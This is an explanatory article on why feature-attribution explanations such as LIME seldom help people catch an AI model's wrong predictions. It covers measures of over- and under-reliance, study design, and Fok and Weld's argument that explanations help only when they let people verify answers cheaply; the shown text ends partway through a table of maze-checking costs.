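# Explanations that help people catch wrong model predictions

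## Why feature attributions rarely reveal a wrong prediction

Explainable AI is machine learning research that tries to make the output of AI models understandable to people. Much of it concerns decisions that people make with a model's advice. The model receives a case, such as a loan application or a patient's record, and outputs a prediction. The person sees the case, the prediction and often an explanation, and then accepts or rejects the prediction.

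A person who reviews a model's predictions improves accuracy only by catching some of the model's mistakes. Most experiments have found that explanations do not help with this, although someone who can see why the model gave its answer should notice when the reasons are bad. The explanations in most of these experiments were feature attributions. Researchers call accepting a wrong prediction over-reliance; *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Rejecting correct predictions also lowers accuracy, so a useful explanation has to make people more sceptical of wrong predictions than of right ones.

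### How a feature attribution works

A feature attribution scores each feature of the input, such as a word, pixel or table column, by how much it contributed to the prediction. People usually see the scores as coloured highlights on a text or as a heat map over an image.

In an invented example, a sentiment classifier, which sorts reviews into positive and negative, labels this film review positive: "The photography is gorgeous and both leads are charming. Two hours later I wanted my evening back." The attribution highlights "gorgeous" and "charming" and leaves the other words almost unmarked.

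*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a widely used way to obtain such scores. LIME needs no access to the model's internals. It makes thousands of copies of the review, deletes a random selection of words from each, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then fits a linear formula to the results, in which each word that is present adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The formula is limited to a few words, for instance ten, so that a person can understand it. Copies that keep most of the original text count for more in the fit, because the formula is meant to describe how the model behaves on text similar to this review.

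Let *f*(*z*) be the classifier's probability of "positive" for a copy *z*, and *g*(*z*) the formula's value. LIME chooses the word weights that minimise the sum, over all copies, of π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))². The factor π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance *D* between the copy and the original review *x* grows, and σ sets how quickly. The fitted weights are the attribution. If the probability of "positive" is about 0.2 lower in copies without "charming", other words being equal, "charming" gets a weight of about 0.2.

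For images, LIME greys out patches of similar neighbouring pixels instead of deleting words. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a photograph containing an acoustic guitar. Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" the highest probability (0.32), followed by "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). The patches LIME highlighted suggested that the network chose "electric guitar" because of the fretboard.

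### Sensible highlights under a wrong label

A fretboard is a good reason to think an image shows a guitar, but not to prefer "electric" to "acoustic", because acoustic guitars have fretboards too. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that the explanation increases trust in the network "even if the top predicted class is wrong", because it shows that the network was not behaving unreasonably. That may be a fair view of the network as a whole, but the extra trust makes someone who must accept or reject this one label more likely to accept it, even though it is wrong.

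The film review has the same problem. The classifier did rely on "gorgeous" and "charming", which are positive words, but the review is negative because of its last sentence, which isn't highlighted. An attribution shows which words the model used. To check whether the label follows from the whole text, the person still has to read the review, as they would have without the AI. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) warns that such sentiment highlights can create a false sense of trust when the model errs, and argues more broadly that explanations help only as far as they let people verify the answer.

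LIME's highlights can be inaccurate because it only approximates the model, but that seems to be just part of the problem. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested how much accuracy matters by simulating both the data and the AI, so they knew exactly which stretch of a curve determined each classification. Their 200 participants saw highlights that overlapped with the true stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and had to predict how the AI would classify each curve. They did worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%. Even with perfect highlights, only some of them predicted the AI's decisions well above chance.

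Predicting what a model will output is also a different skill from judging whether the output is right. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that written explanations from language models helped people predict the models' answers to related questions. Participants were told to set aside their own beliefs about the correct answer. Someone who sees "gorgeous" and "charming" in colour can confidently predict that the classifier's label is "positive", even though that label is wrong.

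People's ratings of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it helps them catch errors. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) gave 136 participants reading-comprehension questions along with an AI's answers, half of them wrong. Participants found highlights drawn by other people more helpful than machine-made ones. But the group shown integrated gradients, an attribution method that received the lowest ratings for helpfulness and trust, scored highest. Two groups with no explanation also scored above the groups with human highlights or ChatGPT explanations. The result is suggestive at most, because the differences between groups were not statistically significant and distrusting the AI in general raises scores when half its answers are wrong.

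### Odd highlights under a right label

A correct prediction can also come with a strange explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of test messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either belief. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A person who rejected every prediction based on irrelevant words would have rejected mostly correct predictions on these test messages.

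In a second demonstration, they deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it learned to label snowy pictures "wolf". They showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing any explanation, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing the highlighted patches, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

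This is a success for feature attribution, but the students found a fault in the model, not a wrong prediction. The classifier relied on snow both when it labelled wolves correctly and when it mistook one husky for a wolf, so a student still had to look at the animal to identify the mistake.

People also do not reliably treat a strange explanation as a warning. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) summarises earlier research in which most participants who saw a correct AI decision with a flawed explanation tried to reconcile the two before doubting the decision. Fok and Weld likewise expect people to explain away a highlight that clashes with their intuition. This habit makes people less likely to reject correct predictions needlessly, but presumably also less likely to reject wrong ones.

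### Testing highlights against a confidence score

Many early studies reported that explanations improve decisions, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one experiment on fake reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI alone 87.0%, and people with the AI 74.6%. With a gap that large, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not they can spot its errors.

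Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The three tasks were judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging Amazon book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI, a fine-tuned version of the language model RoBERTa, was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each set and on 65% of the 20 LSAT questions. In pilot studies, people without help had scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 crowd workers and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition.

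Some participants worked alone, and others saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence as a percentage. The remaining groups saw an explanation on top of that. For the reviews it consisted of LIME highlights, in one of these forms:

- highlights for the recommended label only;
- highlights for both labels, in different colours;
- an adaptive version, which added the highlights for the other label only when the AI's confidence was low.

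To test whether better highlights would help, one group got adaptive highlights that a researcher had picked by hand. LSAT participants read short written arguments instead, because highlights cannot easily convey a logical argument. All participants learned after each item whether their answer was correct. Those who judged reviews also earned a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which they could not reach just by following the AI.

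On the beer reviews, participants who saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence averaged 89% accuracy, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. When a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone, this is called complementary performance. Participants who also saw highlights for the recommended label averaged 88%, which was not significantly different. None of the explanations, including the hand-picked highlights, did significantly better than the confidence score alone on any of the three tasks.

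These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the recommended answer made participants more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. If an AI is right on 42 of 50 reviews (84%), a gain of one percentage point in participants' accuracy on those 42 offsets a loss of about five points on the other 8. Overall accuracy can therefore stay level while people catch noticeably fewer errors.

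The book reviews were an exception, because highlights for the recommended label raised accuracy on the AI's errors by 5% compared with showing the confidence score. Most of these errors were on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw the AI fail in obvious cases and learned to rely on it less. If so, participants recognized the errors from their own knowledge rather than from the highlights.

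The study also suggests how highlights can mislead. One book review opened with praise and ended with criticism, and the AI recommended "positive" with 62.7% confidence. With only the praise highlighted, a participant could easily stop reading before the criticism. Highlighting the negative sentence as well reduced this kind of over-reliance in the pilot study, but it also lowered accuracy somewhat when the AI was right. Participants' written accounts of their strategies also suggest that explanations encouraged skimming. In 29 of the accounts that the researchers coded, participants mentioned using explanations to skim the text faster, while only 17 mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning.

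The participants were crowd workers on everyday tasks, and Bansal and colleagues caution that the result may not carry over to specialists, but it is consistent with other findings. Fok and Weld list nineteen decision tasks on which researchers tested feature importance scores or attribution maps without finding complementary performance. An explanation could still help people catch more errors without meeting that demanding standard.

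### Whether the pattern persists

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested heat maps on visual puzzles in which the solver works out a missing panel from eight others. The researchers made the maps by sliding a blank 20-by-20-pixel window across each panel and recording how much the model's score for its chosen answer changed. The maps showed the size of each change but not its direction, so a bright region may have counted for or against the answer.

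In one experiment, 100 students in five groups each solved ten puzzles. The group without AI help got 24.6% right. The other four groups had help from an AI that was right on six of the ten puzzles, and they got between 53.5% and 60.5% right. The heat map group's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the group that saw only the AI's answer. In a smaller experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing either a heat map or a paragraph from a language model. These explanations made the students more confident but not more accurate. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, then was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, was 3.66 at first, 3.61 after the AI's answer and 3.81 after the explanation. On puzzles where the AI was wrong, accuracy was 33.67% both before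 and after the explanation.

The larger experiment had only 20 students per group, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. In the same research, written explanations did help on LSAT questions, where participants corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% when they saw only its answer. However, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations from a language model increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones and did not meaningfully improve accuracy.

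Recent evidence on tabular data is mixed. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does Not Fit all*, reanalysed the decisions of 242 people on loan and job applications, comparing attributions for the individual case with general descriptions of the model. The attributions raised accuracy when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, they reduced over-reliance among people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking and increased it among people who do. This difference is based on 133 decisions, and the analysis had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether attributions are better than no explanation.

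The designs that have done better give people something to check the prediction against. Some show labelled examples that resemble the input, sometimes with lines joining the matching image patches, and some show source passages where people can look up the answer. Other designs filter the highlights by what the user considers relevant, or set out the model's reasoning in steps that people can inspect one at a time.

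## Measuring whether people catch more errors

Researchers need two rates to check whether an explanation makes people more sceptical of wrong predictions than of correct ones. The error-detection rate is the share of wrong predictions that people reject. If they reject 40%, the 60% they accept is over-reliance. The false-rejection rate, which many researchers call under-reliance, is the share of correct predictions that people reject.

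Neither rate means much alone, because a person who rejects every prediction, including the correct ones, catches every error. Studies still often leave one out. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should. Sixteen reported the accuracy of people's final decisions and 13 reported over-reliance, but only 8 reported under-reliance.

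### Accuracy depends on how often the model is wrong

Suppose a task has two possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative", so that anyone who rejects a wrong prediction ends up with the right answer. Let *D* be the error-detection rate, *F* the false-rejection rate and *e* the base rate of errors, meaning the share of the predictions shown to people that are wrong. Then

accuracy = *e* × *D* + (1 − *e*) × (1 − *F*).

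Accuracy is an average of two success rates, one on wrong predictions and one on correct predictions, weighted by how common each kind is, so the same behaviour can look good or bad depending on how many of the predictions are wrong.

In an invented example, people who see only a classifier's predictions reject 40% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. Adding an explanation makes them warier of every prediction, and they reject 60% of the wrong ones and 22% of the correct ones.

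| Base rate of errors | Accuracy without the explanation | Accuracy with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 69% |
| 10% | 85% | 76.2% |

The explanation raises the share of wrong predictions that people catch by 20 percentage points, but it also raises the share of correct predictions they reject by 12 points. It therefore improves their overall accuracy only when more than 37.5% of predictions are wrong. A researcher who tested it on predictions that were wrong half the time would report a gain of four points, even though a company whose classifier is wrong one time in ten would lose almost nine points by adopting it.

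Researchers may show many wrong predictions because, at a 10% error rate, a participant who judges 20 cases sees only two errors. But a high error rate rewards general suspicion. If nine in ten predictions are wrong, a participant who rejects all of them without reading scores 90%. A reader can correct for this by using the experiment's *D* and *F* in the formula with the error rate of the intended setting, although people may also behave differently when errors are rare.

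How often people accept the AI's advice overall is an even worse measure of whether they catch its errors than accuracy is. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow it 66.7% of the time. Their accuracy is 100% if they reject only wrong recommendations, but 33.3% if they reject only correct ones.

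### Separating better judgement from more rejection

Signal detection theory is a statistical framework for measuring how well someone can tell two kinds of event apart, in this case wrong and correct predictions. The theory assumes that each prediction arouses some suspicion, and that the person rejects the prediction when the suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong predictions arouse more suspicion on average, but some correct predictions arouse more than some wrong ones. In the standard version, suspicion follows a bell curve for each kind of prediction, and both curves have the same spread.

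Two quantities then describe the person's behaviour:

*d′* = *z*(*D*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*D*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

The function *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. The sensitivity *d′* is the distance between the averages of the two curves. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses the same definition for people working with automatic classifiers. At *d′* = 0 they cannot tell the two kinds apart, and the larger *d′* is, the more easily they can. The criterion *c* describes the threshold, and is positive for someone who is reluctant to reject and negative for someone who rejects readily.

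An explanation that helps people recognise errors has to raise *d′*. In the invented example, *d′* is about 1.0 both with and without the explanation, while *c* falls from 0.77 without it to 0.26 with it. The explanation made people more willing to reject predictions but no better at telling which ones to reject.

*Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that recommended an answer with one that played devil's advocate. The devil's advocate consistently lowered over-reliance but raised under-reliance, so measuring over-reliance alone would have made it look like a success.

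Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied signal detection theory to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When people's own answers differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong, a *d′* of only about 0.4. Across 16 conditions with explanations, drawn from four of the datasets, Berger and colleagues found no clear overall change in sensitivity or criterion. Comparing their figures with those from other studies requires some care, because they left out cases where the person already agreed with the AI and counted accepting correct advice as the success, which reverses the sign of *c*.

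If a participant catches every error, *d′* can't be calculated because *z*(100%) is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of cases, so ten rejections out of ten count as 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction to measure how well people distinguish AI teammates from human ones. The correction has a large effect on *d′* when each participant sees few wrong predictions, so a careful study also reports the raw rates.

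### Comparing people with the AI alone

When an AI is more accurate than people, its help can improve their accuracy and still leave them less accurate than the AI alone. This happened in Lai and Tan's experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews. Many researchers therefore look for complementary performance, which means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone.

In a task with two answers, the AI alone has an accuracy of 1 − *e*, so by the formula above, the pair is more accurate than the AI only if *e* × *D* is larger than (1 − *e*) × *F*. This means people must reject more wrong predictions than correct ones. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the error-detection rate has to be more than nine times the false-rejection rate. If it is right 99% of the time, the rate has to be more than 99 times as high. When people reject 40% of wrong predictions and 10% of correct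 ones, the pair is more accurate than an AI that is right half the time, but less accurate than one that is right 90% of the time.

However, Fok and Weld point out that regulations may require human judgement even where the AI is more accurate. In that setting, a design that raises *d′* is useful if it brings the human-AI team's accuracy closer to the AI's own.

Some experiments also leave almost no room for complementary performance. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) estimated how well an ideal decision-maker would do by choosing, for each case, between the person's own answer and the AI's. On the fake hotel reviews, this decision-maker would have done only slightly better than the AI alone, so failing to beat the AI on that task is weak evidence that an explanation doesn't help.

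Guo and colleagues also divided participants' losses into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. To separate the two, they imagined an ideal decision-maker who followed the AI exactly as often as the participants did but chose the best cases for doing so. They then reanalysed the LSAT questions from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Participants had followed the AI somewhat too often, but this caused little of their loss, most of which was discrimination loss. This suggests that showing people where the AI was wrong would have helped them far more than telling them to trust it less.

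### Judging reliance by the outcome or by the strategy

Researchers often say that reliance is appropriate when people accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance, because it depends on how each case turns out. They object that it can count sensible decisions as mistakes. Suppose an AI predicts that two borrowers with identical applications will repay, but one of them defaults. By the outcome-graded standard, a loan officer should have accepted one prediction and rejected the other, even though the officer had no way to tell the two cases apart.

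They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which counts reliance as appropriate when people follow the AI wherever it is likely to do better than they would. If a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time, the person should follow the AI when unsure, even if it turns out to be wrong in that case.

The error-detection rate is an outcome-graded measure, so the objection to such measures applies to it. Where outcomes depend partly on chance, as with loans, nobody can catch every error, and a low rate need not mean that people judged badly. The rate is still useful for comparing two designs on the same cases, because chance limits both equally. Strategy-graded reliance is harder to measure, because the researcher has to estimate how likely the person and the AI each were to be right on a given case.

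Perfect outcome-graded reliance does not guarantee good decisions either. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 classes with help from an AI that is right 10% of the time. Its explanations are so easy to verify that both always know whether it is right. They accept its correct answers and classify the other images themselves. On those images, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. Avery's overall accuracy is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, and Blake's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%.

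Both have an error-detection rate of 100% and a false-rejection rate of 0%. The 27-point gap comes from what they do after rejecting an answer. For tasks with more than two possible answers, a study should therefore also report how often people who reject a wrong prediction find the right one.

### Measuring when people change their minds

Someone who accepts a correct prediction may have evaluated it well or may simply have had the same answer in mind. To separate the two, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had participants answer each case alone, then see the AI's advice, then confirm or change their answer. They counted only the cases where the first answer and the advice differed and one of them was right. From these they calculated two measures:

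- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = the number of cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched to its answer, divided by all cases where the person was at first wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = the number of cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person kept their answer, divided by all cases where the person was at first right and the AI was wrong.

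RSR is thus an error-detection rate for cases that the person got right alone, and 1 − RAIR is a false-rejection rate for cases that the person got wrong alone. *IA* is the number of cases where the person was at first right and the AI wrong, and *CA* is the number where the person was at first wrong and the AI right. If people never change an answer that already agrees with the AI's, the person and the AI together are more accurate than the AI alone when RSR × *IA* > (1 − RAIR) × *CA*.

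Schemmer and colleagues used these measures to test LIME highlights on hotel reviews, some of them fake. Each of the 199 participants in the analysis judged 16 reviews, and the AI's advice was wrong on half of them. With highlights, RAIR rose from 29.59% to 38.87%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (*p* = 0.05). RSR fell from 71.87% to 69.45%, but the change was not significant. People may have accepted more good advice with the highlights, but they did not get better at resisting bad advice.

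RSR should be read alongside RAIR, because people who usually keep their own answer will have a high RSR even if they can't tell when the AI is wrong. Without highlights, participants kept their own answer 72% of the time when the AI was wrong (the RSR) and 70% of the time when it was right, so they barely distinguished between the two situations. Treating the group averages as *D* and *F* gives a *d′* of about 0.04 without highlights and 0.23 with them, though this is a rough calculation on cases of unequal difficulty.

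Asking people for an answer before showing them the prediction is now standard. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies did this. It also changes the task, because people may cling to an answer they have committed to. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain their low RAIR. Thinking about a case before seeing the advice may also reduce over-reliance by itself. If the real job presents the case and the prediction together, an experiment that asks for two answers per case can therefore make people look more independent than they will be on the job.

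When nobody gave a first answer before seeing the AI's advice, researchers can estimate the advice's effect by comparison with a separate group that works without AI, as Berger and colleagues did. If 60% of that group disagree with the AI on a case, but only 45% of the people who see its advice do, the advice changed the answers of about a quarter of those who would have disagreed. This calculation cannot show which individuals changed their minds.

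### The comparisons a sound study needs

None of these measures can show that an explanation caused an improvement unless the study also includes the right comparisons. A sound study has the following:

- A condition with no AI. It shows how accurate people are by themselves, and so whether they would have found the right answers anyway.
- A condition with the prediction only. Without it, a gain might come from the prediction and owe nothing to the explanation.
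- A condition with the prediction and the model's confidence. An explanation may help merely because it looks weak when the model is unsure, and a percentage conveys that with less reading.
- A condition with the explanation but no prediction. If people do equally well here, the displayed material helps them with the task and the prediction adds nothing. If they do better, the prediction is leading them astray.
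- The same cases in every condition. Otherwise one group may get easier cases or a different share of wrong predictions.

In three results from the studies that Fok and Weld reviewed, people achieved complementary performance with explanations, but people who saw only the prediction and its confidence achieved it too, so these results do not show that the explanations produced it. Two of the results came from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, and the third used similar labelled examples as the explanation.

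Lai and Tan's experiment on hotel reviews used a heat map with random highlights as another control. According to Guo and colleagues, participants who saw it beside the prediction followed the AI more often, and were more accurate, than those who saw only the prediction. Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is fake, but they could still raise accuracy by making people agree more often with an AI that was much more accurate than they were. Real highlights helped more than random ones, but part of their benefit may also have come from making people agree with the AI more often.

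Using the same cases is harder when the same people take part in every condition. In a study of melanoma diagnosis by Chanda and colleagues, which Berger and colleagues reanalysed, 116 clinicians judged a set of skin lesions alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with its explanation. Accuracy did not improve in the last round, but if it had, the gain could have come from seeing the lesions a third time. A study of colonoscopy videos by Reverberi and colleagues left at least two weeks between sessions, which makes it less likely that doctors remembered a case. Randomly assigning each person to one condition avoids the problem but requires more participants.

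### Time and practice

People who spend longer on a case may catch more errors even without an explanation. A study should therefore report the time per case in each condition, ideally separately for correct and wrong predictions. If an explanation doubles the time, the fair comparison is with people who spend the same amount of time without it. Fok and Weld count making decisions more efficiently as a possible form of complementary performance, so a design that halves the time without changing accuracy is also an improvement.

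Fast workers can also distort the results. For *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind experiment, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) paid people by the hour to check the facts in AI-written sentences. Without AI help, 475 people each rated about 25 sentences an hour on average. The researchers used only each person's first 28 ratings, so that fast raters would not count more than slow ones.

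Practice can change how much an explanation helps. As the raters in this experiment got better at the task, search results and quotations that helped at first stopped helping, and displays that also gave the AI's verdict began to do harm. A gain measured in a single session with beginners may therefore not last in a job that people do every day. Feedback after each case can also teach people where the AI tends to fail, as Bansal and colleagues suspected with the book reviews. A study should state how much training and feedback people had, and report early and late cases separately.

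## Deciding whether an answer can be checked cheaply

Before choosing an explanation, a designer should find out whether checking an answer takes less effort than working one out. Few people can solve a large maze at a glance, but almost anyone can follow a drawn path and see whether it crosses a wall. Checking the label on a film review takes about as much effort as choosing one, because both require reading the whole review.

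Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only as far as they let people verify the AI's answer, and that this is why most explanations fail and a few succeed. Verifiability is the degree to which an explanation lets a person check whether an answer is correct with less effort than solving the task would take. They admit that the thesis may look self-evident, but most research on explainable AI has pursued other goals, such as models simple enough to understand and explanations that accurately describe how a model reached its output.

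### Finding a solution and checking one

Fok and Weld take their main analogy from NP-complete problems in computer science. Nobody has found a fast general method for solving these problems, but a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points share a colour. A network of 20 points has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible colourings, and a naive search may have to try many of them. Someone checking a finished colouring only has to compare the two ends of each link, which takes 40 comparisons if the network has 40 links. Computer scientists call the finished colouring a certificate.

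A path drawn through a maze works the same way. It saves a person from exploring dead ends, so the effort grows only with the length of the path. Maze solving isn't itself NP-complete, since a computer can search even a large maze quickly, so the comparison is only about the person's effort.

A person who sees only the AI's answer must trust it, ignore it or solve the maze. If the AI also shows the path, the person can check it, accept the answers that pass and solve only the remaining mazes. This can produce complementary performance even when the AI is less accurate than the person. If the AI is right on 60% of mazes and the person can solve 80% of the others, together they get 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 92% right.

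An explanation can help people check an AI's answer without describing how the AI found it. Suppose an AI guessed the exit to a maze and a separate program then drew a valid path to it. The path would misrepresent how the AI works, but it would still prove the answer right. Fok and Weld compare this to people who solve a problem by intuition and then justify the answer by careful reasoning. An explanation can also be accurate but useless for checking. The full list of weights in a large linear model describes exactly how the model works, but nobody could use it to check a prediction.

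Explanations in the same format can differ in how easily they let people check an answer. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, one highlighted sentence that names Ulm is enough when the source is a trusted encyclopaedia. But one highlighted sentence in a film review doesn't show whether the review as a whole is positive.

### When an explanation settles only part of the question

Suppose an AI is asked whether a maze has any path from the entrance to the exit. A legal path proves that it does, but an illegal path proves only that that path fails, since another may exist. Fok and Weld call this one-sided verifiability. If the AI wrongly answers "yes", the person can see that its path crosses a wall and so doesn't prove the answer, but must still search the maze to learn the right one. If the AI wrongly answers "no", it has no path to draw, so the person has nothing to check.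 Drawn paths would therefore do little to help people catch the errors of an AI that tends to overlook paths.

An explanation can make an answer easier to check even if it leaves part of the checking to the person. Fok and Weld expect that highlighting 90% of the path to the exit could be enough to improve decisions, because the person would only have to find the last stretch. They did not test this, but later research is consistent with it. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting users from manipulative chatbots, reports that people relied less on wrong answers when they saw partial AI solutions than when they saw no explanation, and less still when they saw complete solutions.

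In another variant, the maze has three exits and the person must decide which has the shortest route from the start. The AI names one exit and draws a path to it. The person can confirm that the path is legal, but not that it is shorter than the routes to the other two exits. Fok and Weld conjecture that this explanation would not produce complementary performance, but that showing the shortest path to each exit would. Even then, the three paths settle the question only if the person can be sure that each is the shortest route to its exit, which is easy in a maze without loops and harder in one with many loops.

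Many practical decisions are more like this variant than the simple maze. Choosing the best treatment or the most likely diagnosis means comparing options, and evidence for only the recommended option cannot show that it is better than the others. Highlighting the fretboard in the guitar photograph had the same problem.

Feature attributions can at best reveal a fatal flaw, as when a model diagnoses lung cancer from a scan but the highlighted region is outside the lung. Fok and Weld think such cases are rare. Even then the doctor saves no time, because they still have to read the scan from scratch to find out whether the diagnosis is right.

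For some tasks, no explanation can establish the answer because the available information doesn't determine it. The two identical loan applications were one example. Fok and Weld also cite recidivism prediction, which means predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. An explanation might still help someone notice errors in the data, such as the wrong age or another person's conviction, but not errors that come from chance.

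### Four conditions from group psychology

Psychologists had studied a similar problem in groups of people who solve problems together. Patrick Laughlin and John Adamopoulos called a solution demonstrable if a member who has it can show the others that it is right. Fok and Weld list their four conditions:

1. The group agrees on a verbal or mathematical system, such as a vocabulary or the rules of algebra.
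2. The group has enough information to reach a solution within that system.
3. Members who cannot solve the problem know enough to recognise and accept a correct solution.
4. The member who has the solution has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

Laughlin and Ellis found that on problems with demonstrable solutions, a group needs only one member with the right answer to succeed. Sudoku, the Tower of Hanoi and mathematical problems have such solutions. When a task calls for an evaluative or aesthetic judgement, no member can prove an answer right, and the group succeeds by reaching a consensus.

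When an AI gives advice, it takes the place of the group member who has the solution. A prediction of recidivism fails the second condition because the records do not contain the answer. A correctly annotated X-ray may fail the third if the person looking at it is a patient rather than a radiologist. A label alone fails the fourth because it does not demonstrate that the answer is correct.

These conditions explain how people come to accept a right answer. To catch a wrong one, people must also notice where a demonstration fails. This is easier in a human group, because a member can question a doubtful step and get a reply. Most explanations researchers have tested are fixed displays that people can't question.

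### Fok and Weld's table of experiments

Fok and Weld supported the thesis with a table of 29 results, each for one task in one study. For each result, they recorded whether the explanation enabled verification and whether people achieved complementary performance with it.

| Complementary performance | Results | Explanation coded as enabling verification |
|---|---|---|
| No | 21 | 0 |
| Unclear | 3 | 0 |
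| Yes | 5 | 5 |

The three unclear results are ones people also achieved without the explanation. One of the five successes was on a maze task, and the other four were on question answering.

The two codings match perfectly, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Fok and Weld do not describe how they selected the studies or decided which explanations enable verification. Knowing the results may influence that decision, and some cases are debatable. In two of the studies, people answered multiple-choice questions about long texts with the help of written arguments. Fok and Weld coded the arguments as unverifiable in the study that failed and verifiable in the one that succeeded. The successful study let people interact with the AI, which may justify the difference, but another coder could have judged otherwise.

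The successes differ from the failures in more than verifiability. Almost all of the failures used feature attributions on tasks such as predicting income or recidivism, and none of the successes used feature attributions on tasks of that kind. In several of the failures, the AI was also far more accurate than the people, which leaves little room for complementary performance. A stronger test would keep the task the same and vary only how much effort people need to check an answer.

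### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They started from a cost-benefit model that treats over-reliance as a choice, whereas other researchers had attributed it to cognitive biases or to a tendency to trust anything that comes with an explanation. In this model, people weigh the time and mental effort each way of working takes against its benefits, and choose the one with the best balance, often without being aware of it. For example, people rarely send an automatically suggested reply to an important email from their boss, because a blunder would be worse than the effort of writing the reply themselves.

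Vasconcelos and colleagues state the model in words, but a simple version in numbers shows what it implies. Let *e* be the base rate of errors, *s* the time it takes to solve the task, *v* the time it takes to check the AI's answer, and *L* the cost of ending up with a wrong answer, expressed in minutes of work. Assume for now that a check always reveals whether the answer is right and that the person always solves the task correctly. The expected costs are then:

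- accepting the AI's answer: *e* × *L*
- solving the task alone: *s*
- checking the answer, and solving the task only if the answer is wrong: *v* + *e* × *s*

Let *e* be the probability that an answer is wrong, *v* the effort of checking it, *s* the effort of solving the problem oneself, and *L* the loss from accepting a wrong answer, all but *e* in the same units. Suppose checking catches every error, and the person then solves the problem themselves. Checking is better than accepting the answer unchecked when *v* < *e* × (*L* − *s*), and better than solving the problem from the start when *v* < (1 − *e*) × *s*. A rational person checks only if both conditions hold.

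Suppose a wrong answer costs as much as ten minutes of work. A hard maze takes five minutes to solve, and an easy one takes 15 seconds. In the hard maze, following a highlighted path takes 30 seconds, while following written directions ("left, up, right ...") takes three minutes. In the easy maze, following the path takes as long as solving the maze. These are the expected costs in minutes, with the lowest in bold:

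| Situation | Accept | Solve | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maze, highlighted path, AI wrong 20% of the time | 2.0 | 5.0 | **1.5** |
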